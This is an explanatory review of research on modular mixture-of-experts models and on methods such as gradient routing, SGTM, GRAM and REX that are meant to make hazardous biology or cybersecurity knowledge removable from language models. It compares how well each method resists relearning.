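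Different documents on the same subject use the same experts in EMO. Training forces tokens from one document to share a pool of experts, but the pools could have followed writing style or web page layout instead of subject. Wang and colleagues checked this on 20 million web documents already labeled by subject. They averaged the routing for each of 24 subjects and compared the averages by cosine similarity. In the standard model, most pairs of subjects had a similarity above 0.6. In EMO, the similarity was mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related subjects resembled each other more than unrelated ones. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model.

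The standard model's clusters don't rule out some routing by subject. Clustering picks out the strongest pattern, which can be word type even if the routing also has weaker preferences for subjects, like those Zhou and colleagues found in six ordinary models. Those preferences were evidently too weak for a small group of experts to work alone.

EMO's groups were also worse at questions that belong to no subject. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, groups of 32 and 8 experts from a version trained on 130 billion tokens did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, though they matched or beat those models on the other subjects. This would be expected if each group covers only part of the full model's knowledge.

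### Whether the full model loses anything

Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that EMO performs slightly worse as a full model than a standard model, though they write that it matches standard performance. Min also promises modularity without any loss in overall performance in *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, a conference talk on the approach.

| | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five generative tests | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
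|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO, 1 trillion tokens | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Standard, 130 billion tokens | 60.1 | 51.0 | 37.5 | 15.8 | 5.2 |
| EMO, 130 billion tokens | 59.1 | 49.2 | 38.1 | 15.5 | 4.2 |

EMO is behind in four of the five columns at both training lengths and slightly ahead on MMLU at both. The gap on the generative tests is 1.8 points at both lengths. Those tests have nearly 40,000 questions together, so a lucky selection of questions can't explain it. There was only one training run of each kind, and a different random start might have changed the scores, but chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern twice. The 1.9-point difference on GSM8K is less certain by itself, though it is about a seventh of the standard model's score.

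The generative tests combine questions about a given passage with questions that require remembered facts, so the average does not show which ability suffered. A loss of facts would fit the theory that separate storage uses weights less efficiently, because several pools would have to learn the same common material. Whichever ability suffered, the loss is much smaller than the standard model's when it keeps only a quarter of its experts.

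It could be larger in a bigger or more heavily trained model. EMO saw about 71 tokens per weight, compared with nearly 1,200 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it had less to fit into each weight. EMO is also small by current standards. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open model with 535 billion parameters and 384 experts per layer, which finished its main training on 18 trillion tokens in November 2026. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, so it is also unclear whether small groups of experts could hold the much more detailed knowledge of a strong model.

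### Assigning subjects in advance

Earlier researchers chose the subjects themselves. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the three copies and the original into a single model, using the MLP layers from each as one of four experts and averaging the attention weights. They trained the combined model on all the text for another 80 billion tokens.

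The combined model averaged 47.9% on the tests. A model that began with four identical experts and used slightly more computation averaged 47.3%, so assigning subjects in advance made little difference to overall ability. Once the experts trained together, their use only partly matched their assigned subjects. With load balancing, the code expert became the busiest one for mathematics as well as code. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily for everything and hardly used the code expert.

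The subjects overlapped. Before the merger, training Llama-2 on mathematics raised its score on a programming test from 12.8% to 25.0%. An expert trained on one subject can therefore also gain skills for another.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoided joint training so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner freezes a public model and adds a copy of its MLP layers as a second expert. The owner then trains only this copy and its row of router weights on their data. Because every new expert learns to work beside the same frozen model, the experts can later run together. In a version with four experts, training each expert on its own, without the frozen model, lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

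After a short round of router training on public text, the four-expert version scored 47.8. An ordinary MoE model trained on the combined data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation, which was enough to cover only half of it. With twice the computation and all the data, it scored 51.5. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the score by up to 3.7 points, although part of that gap may be due to the extra computation.

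Freezing the rest of the model also limits what an expert can learn, evidently because some skills depend on weights outside the experts. *FlexOlmo* applied the method to general text, but *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that it failed in the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. An expert for tool use scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 with them trainable, because the frozen model could not learn the new tokens that tool calls require.

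### Sorting tokens without documents

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had the same aim as EMO and also used no subject labels. They adapted a loss from *Mod-Squad* (2022), a vision model that linked experts to known tasks, and applied it to single tokens:

loss = −H(m) + average of H(m | x)

H(m) is the entropy of the experts' overall use, which measures how even that use is, and H(m | x) is the entropy of the router's shares for one token x. Training with this loss therefore spreads the work more evenly across experts while concentrating each token's shares on fewer of them.

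Shen and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters in this way, then fine-tuned it on Python code with an extra loss that concentrated the work in a few experts. They could then delete 40–50% of the parameters without lowering the model's score on a programming test. Deleting whole layers did more damage. They did not compare their pruned model with a standard MoE model pruned in the same way.

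When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their model did no better than standard MoE models and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40% of its experts. The loss may explain this, because it doesn't reward the router for sending tokens from the same document to the same experts. A router could satisfy both terms of the loss perfectly by sending every "the" to one expert and every comma to another.

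Shen and colleagues compared ModuleFormer with dense models and with a version trained with a standard balancing loss, though Wang and colleagues say they compared it only with dense models. The version with the standard loss had similar test scores, but its use of experts varied less between kinds of text. The ModuleFormer loss therefore made routing depend more on subject, though apparently not enough for small groups of experts to work alone.

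### A sufficient group may not be the only one

EMO shows that a small group of experts can be enough to handle a subject. It does not show that deleting the group would remove the model's ability in that subject, because the remaining experts might also handle it. Wang and colleagues propose that an app for children could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content, and that developers could restrict access to biomedical knowledge. But they did not test either idea, or measure what a model could still do in a subject after losing that subject's experts.

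Deleting a subject's group of experts may not work as a way to remove that subject from the model. If each of the 16 MMLU subjects keeps 32 of the 128 experts in a layer, the average expert belongs to four subjects' groups, so deleting the mathematics group would remove experts that other subjects use. Mathematics would probably also survive in the remaining experts. Pool sizes were random, and 79% of documents had a pool of more than 32 experts, so most mathematical documents trained many experts outside the group that is best for mathematics.

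In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the group alone. One likely reason is that the router again sent some tokens to other experts.

When Shi and colleagues deleted FlexOlmo's news expert, the model became worse at writing news stories, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. Only that expert had learned from the news collection, so deleting it removes everything the model learned from that data. But most of the ability to write news remains, since the public model scored 76.0 for news writing before it had any news expert, compared with 80.7 for the complete FlexOlmo.

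A proper test of EMO would delete the 32 mathematics experts in each layer, then measure both mathematics and the other subjects, with 32 random experts deleted for comparison. Wang and colleagues have released EMO and the standard model, so anyone can run this test. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested an ordinary model, Cohere's Command A+, by ablation and concluded that its apparent modularity "mostly dissolves". Removal works better when developers train experts specifically for it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), deleting such experts lowered one model's score on the targeted subject from 81.7% to 42.8%, while its general score fell only from 80.7% to 78.7%.

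## Models trained so that a subject can be cut out

EMO's training makes a small group of experts sufficient for a subject, but it doesn't stop the rest of the model from learning the subject too. To delete a subject, a developer has to keep it out of the remaining weights. Leaving the relevant text out of the training data does this, but then anyone who legitimately needs the knowledge, such as a vaccine researcher, needs a second model. The alternative is to train on all the text and control which weights learn from which parts.

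### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a general way of doing this. All the weights still take part in every prediction, but text with a given label may change only the weights that the developers have set aside for it. After training, they delete those weights. (Boglioni and colleagues planted facts in known weights in much the same way.)

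Suppose a toy model has two weights, a general weight of 0.5 and a biology weight of 0.1, and its output on a biology text is their sum. The right output is 1, so the model's output of 0.6 is too low by 0.4. An ordinary training step might raise both weights by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.3, which corrects the error. If we then delete the biology weight, the model still outputs 0.7, so half of what it learned remains. Gradient routing lets only the biology weight change, so that weight rises to 0.5 over several steps. Deleting it then leaves an output of 0.5, the same as if the model had never been trained on the text.

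Now suppose the model trains on a similar text without a label, so both weights can change. The biology weight already supplies the missing 0.5, so there is no error to correct and the general weight stays the same. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and propose that it explains why labeling only some of the relevant text can be enough.

They saw signs of it in a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", training could change only the weights that write to one particular number in the running vector. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although training on those words had no such restriction.

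In another test, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories had labels, deleting the designated neurons removed more than training a new model without the labelled stories did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all the forest and tree stories had labels, training a new model without them gave the most lasting removal, and gradient routing, after a correction for the general damage, resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that replaces a topic's running vectors with noise.

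The largest test was on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the model used them for much more than virology. The team trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 on web text. This is evidence that the removal was selective, though retraining on only two documents is a weak attempt to recover the knowledge.

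### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways. The earlier version stopped the training signal partway through the network, which also altered what other weights learned, and some shared weights could still learn from the restricted text. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) calculates the change to every weight as usual and then discards the changes that it does not allow. It also trains the model to work without the designated weights:

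| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Only the designated ones |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the designated ones | All except the designated ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons were reserved for biology. An automatic classifier labelled the articles, and 90% of the non-biology articles were treated as unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a filter that removed the biology articles, and with a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

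They expressed the results as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model trained on all the data could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Test articles | SGTM | Biology filtered out | Related subjects filtered out too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

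The numbers are negative because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on more text about the remaining subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it reduced performance on the related subjects far more than the simple filter did. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the models at the same loss on other subjects, and by that standard SGTM had the highest loss on biology throughout. They found the same pattern when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead.

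The biology was hard to relearn after SGTM. When the team fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model, equivalent to two-thirds of the about 137 million in the whole training set. The model trained with the strict filter needed the same number, the one with the simple filter 85 million, and the RMU model only 13 million. Part of SGTM's resistance came from its poorer general performance. When the team stopped training the filtered models early to match that performance, SGTM resisted relearning about as well as the simple filter. Its loss also fell faster at the start, so some of the biology was probably only hidden.

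SGTM also made the model bad at biology before anyone deleted the designated weights, with a penalty of 85%. A model evidently cannot learn a subject normally when the subject is restricted to 1.6% of the neurons and one attention head per layer, even though those weights can use the results of all the others. Shilov and colleagues then let biology text change the token vectors and the neurons' output weights, and gave biology 256 neurons per layer. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%. Sharing more weights made the model better at biology and the removal less complete, as the theory of shared storage predicts.

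### Where unlabelled text goes

Absorption matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Shilov and colleagues tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They trained a model with complete labels, then gave it new stories without restricting which weights each story could change. They measured how strongly each story would change each group of weights, relative to the group's size. Spanish stories mostly affected the Spanish weights, and English stories mostly affected the rest. The Spanish weights responded clearly more to Spanish than to English, but the other weights responded only slightly more to English than to Spanish.

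To measure how much Spanish the other weights learned, the team left some of the Spanish text unlabelled during training, then deleted the Spanish weights and compared the model with ordinary ones trained on English and a little Spanish. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the deletion it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

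This is a favourable case because Spanish and English stories share few words. Biology and medicine overlap much more, so text about one would probably leak more into weights meant for the other.

### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off independently. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small MLPs beside the normal one in each layer of a dense model. The layer's output is

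h = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

where E₁ is the normal MLP, the other E's are the added modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The labels decide which modules run during training, so there is no router. With four modules, one training run yields 16 possible combinations of subjects.

Two probabilities control how strictly the training separates them. On virology text, the virology module always learns, and the shared weights learn with probability p_as. On general text, the shared weights always learn, and with probability p_cr a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that general performance does not depend on which modules are on. In the main experiment, p_as was 0.5 and p_cr was 0.2, so the shared weights learned from about half of the virology batches, a much looser rule than SGTM's.

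Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. They recorded an ordinary model's loss throughout its training and fitted a curve to it, which shows how many training steps correspond to any given loss. Then

compute ratio = (steps for the modified model's loss) / (steps for the ordinary model's final loss)

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and its loss at step 6,000 equals the modified model's final loss, the ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio is close to 1 on subjects that should remain and as low as possible on subjects that should be removed.

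They varied p_as in a small model of children's stories that had modules for four story topics. When the shared weights never learned from these topics, the ratio was 0.88 for topics whose module was on and 0.69 for topics whose module was off. When the shared weights always learned from them, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. The same trade-off appeared in SGTM. Whatever the shared weights learn about a subject improves the full model but also remains after the deletion.

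For a more realistic test, they trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general research papers. They added 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM came close to matching models trained separately on data with the unwanted subjects filtered out, both in the knowledge it kept and in the knowledge it lost. It produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each. An unlearning method called MaxEnt also lowered performance on the unwanted subjects, but fine-tuning mostly reversed the drop.

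The separation used a lot of weights. Each module has 49.2 million, more than one for every token of text about its subject. Together the four modules add about 197 million weights, nearly a fifth of the resulting model, to cover 1% of the training text. Only the active modules require computation, but separating most of a model's knowledge this way would require a much larger model.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did nearly as well. They trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small removable add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. The results were similar to GRAM's when one adapter was active, but performance generally fell when several were active together. GRAM also did better when half the training text had no labels. With all the modules off, its average ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both the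 adapters and filtering, which had to treat unlabelled virology as general text. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and kept only virology active. At every size, GRAM closely matched a model trained on general text and virology alone. As the models grew, both fell further behind an ordinary model on the three missing subjects, while their general performance hardly changed. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves in any subject mostly by getting better at language in general, while a larger model also learns things it can learn only from text about the subject.

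The missing subjects also became harder to restore through fine-tuning as the models grew, but the test made this likely because it used about half a million tokens per subject at every size while the training data grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did better on virology than expected from the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they combined gradients at that size without adjusting the amount of virology text to match.

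All these models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, far fewer than current models are, so they were under less pressure to share weights between subjects. Roland and colleagues also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM keep a subject out of most of the weights while the model is learning it, but in a finished model the knowledge has already spread. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, from October 2026, describes the removable experts mentioned at the end of the previous section. Its method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), tries to move hazardous knowledge in existing mixture-of-experts (MoE) models into those experts. The team applied it to biology and cybersecurity in three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer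 plus a shared one and runs eight of the 256 for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to each layer. To choose their starting weights, it counts how often the router picks each existing expert for hazardous text and for general text, and copies the eight with the largest difference. An expert that runs for 12% of hazardous tokens and 10% of general ones has a difference of only 2 points, so it ranks below one that runs for 7% and 1%. The originals stay in the model, but REX scales them down, by half for biology in Qwen3.5.

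Training then continues on both kinds of text, with attention and the shared expert frozen. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. On general text, the new experts get a score of minus infinity so that they cannot run, and only the original experts and the router are updated. The model therefore has to handle general text without the new experts, and no training maintains the hazardous knowledge in the original experts.

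Two extra losses train the router. Let z be the average share of the gate values that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5, one loss is

6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

It disappears once the new experts receive at least 75% of the gate values on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The other loss applies to general text:

max(0, 0.1 − (s₈ − h))

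where s₈ is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the new ones. It disappears when every new expert scores at least 0.1 too low to be chosen. After this training, the new experts' share on hazardous biology text had risen from 17–27% to 65–76% in the three models. On general text it missed the 2% target but was much lower, at most about 20%.

The team then deleted the new experts and applied RMU to the experts in three early layers to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained. The table shows each stage for Qwen3.5 and biology. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

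| State of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts added and trained | 81.8% | 80.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, RMU applied | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU applied, new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| Original with the same RMU treatment only | 41.6% | 81.8% |

The paper's main result is that, in a model that has already undergone RMU, deleting the new experts lowers the hazardous score by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%, and MMLU by under 3. Before RMU, the deletion lowered the hazardous score by only 18.9 points, and the model kept 65% of the original model's lead over guessing. The other two models kept 67% and 84%, and the figures for cybersecurity were between 56% and 90%. Most of the hazardous knowledge was therefore still available from weights outside the removed experts, including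 the original experts that REX had copied to make them.

In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the hazardous score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts left it at 78.9%. The paper concludes that the new experts store the knowledge, but part of the 48.4 points probably has another cause. When the new experts are present, most hazardous tokens pass through them instead of the experts that RMU changed to add noise, so later layers can again use knowledge the model already had. For Qwen3.5 and biology, the new experts' own weights stayed frozen during training, so they gained no knowledge from it.

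### What further training brings back

Fine-tuning on ordinary text shows whether knowledge is missing from a model or only hidden. The team fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, leaving out the life-science parts, and then tested it on hazardous biology again.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, the strongest usable unlearning baseline before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
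| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, new experts present during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The middle row ends at almost the same score the model had after the team deleted the new experts but before they applied RMU (62.9%). The two scores for Intern-S2 are also close, at 64.6% and 64.3%. In these two cases, fine-tuning on unrelated text undid the effect of RMU but did not restore what the deletion had removed. In Gemma 4 and in cybersecurity, the scores returned only part of the way.

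The bottom row, which the paper emphasises, represents a developer who fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the new experts just before release. While those experts are present, hazardous tokens bypass the weights that RMU changed, so training is unlikely to repair those weights. But someone who downloads the released model cannot restore the experts and would have to fine-tune without them. The paper does not test further training of this final version, but the middle row suggests that the score could rise to around 63%. That is still well below the 78.3% of the best unlearning baseline, so deleting the experts gave real protection against this kind of training. The paper also does not test retraining on hazardous biology itself, which is a harder test.

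The deletion also lowered accuracy on legitimate biology questions. On MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, Qwen3.5 fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while on all other subjects it fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the biology and health subjects after the same RMU treatment without any deletion, compared with 68.2% after REX. The removed experts were evidently used for biology in general, not only for its dangerous parts.

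No version of the training moved all the hazardous knowledge into the part that was deleted. The team tested REX on Intern-S2 with and without some of its components, and measured the hazardous score after deletion but before RMU. The score was 68.4% when they only restricted which weights could learn from hazardous text, and 64.3% with the full method. Some of the remaining knowledge must lie in attention or the shared expert, which REX never trains at this stage, and some in the original experts, where it had not faded. Removing it would mean changing weights that the model also uses for other things, which would have the same side effects as ordinary unlearning.

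### Leaving the text out

Data filtering avoids having to find knowledge in the weights, because the model is never trained on text about the subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge filtered out of the training data was hard to restore by fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues got similar results, at least when the filter was accurate.

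Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues built for hazardous biology found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. A less sensitive filter would discard less data but miss more hazardous documents. Modules make this choice easier because the model can still learn from doubtful documents, and absorption keeps some of what it learns from them in the removable weights.

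Even if a filter removed every text about cyberattacks from the training data, the model might still be able to hack. Breaking into a system largely consists of reading code, noticing where it does something its author did not intend, and trying inputs until one works. A model could learn much of this from ordinary texts about programming and debugging.

### Abilities that a model can rebuild

Deleting a module would not remove such an ability any better than filtering the training data does. When the labels are complete, deletion can at best return a model to the state it would be in if it had never read the labelled text, and a well-filtered model is already in that state. Anything the filtered model can still do comes from other text, so a module for cyberattacks would not contain it.

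Small models already show this effect. Roland and colleagues trained models without any stories on certain topics, such as alien encounters. The models still reached an average compute ratio of 0.78 on the missing topics, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens can be learned from other stories. Brief fine-tuning on 128 stories per topic raised the ratio to 0.87. Similarly, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress and restore images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and it could also restore 5 to 9 with little error, since all digits consist of similar strokes.

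Specific facts are harder to rebuild. When Roland and colleagues switched off the virology module, the loss on an example sentence rose mainly on specialist terms and hardly at all on ordinary words. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which RNA a herpes virus produces while it is dormant. This may also be why larger filtered models fell further behind on missing subjects, because the loss on research papers depends heavily on such details. Removal should therefore work better against a danger that depends on obscure facts than against one that depends on skill. Most of the tests in this section measured loss on text or answers to multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about practical skills such as hacking.

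Cloud and colleagues raise the same difficulty for biological weapons. A model might learn enough from general biology to help make a weapon, and a filter broad enough to prevent this could leave the model useless for biology. They hope gradient routing can separate a narrower set of abilities, but acknowledge that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

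Even if facts are missing from a model's weights, a user can supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use hazardous information supplied this way, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM. A model that keeps its general skill in biology can read a virology paper it has never seen and apply the findings.
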